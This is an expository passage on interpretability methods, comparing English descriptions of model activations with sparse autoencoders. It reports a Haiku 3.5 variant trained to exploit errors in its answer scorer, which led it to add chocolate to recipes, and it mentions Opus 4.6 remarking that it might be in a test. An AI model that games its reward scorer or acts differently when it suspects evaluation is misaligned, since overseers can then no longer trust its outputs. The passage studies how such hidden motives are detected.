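A text can express a combination of features that nobody has listed, whereas a sparse autoencoder can combine only the features on its list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this benefit in a version of Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. As a result of this training, the model put chocolate into recipes. A sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive, while descriptions in English sometimes stated the motive directly. According to Anthropic, automated investigators without access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with these descriptions, and less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

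People can also read English without learning a new vocabulary, while a sparse dictionary may have millions of entries. But they can't read the reconstructor that turns the text back into a vector, which contains most of a large language model. The effect of a word such as "mouse" on the vector depends on the rest of the description, so the holist's objection to separate meanings applies to words as much as to latent features.

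A fixed list also makes it possible to say which of its features are inactive. A description has room for only some of what an activation contains, so a topic's absence from the description is only weak evidence that the activation lacks it. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but the descriptions didn't mention this even at tokens right next to the remark.
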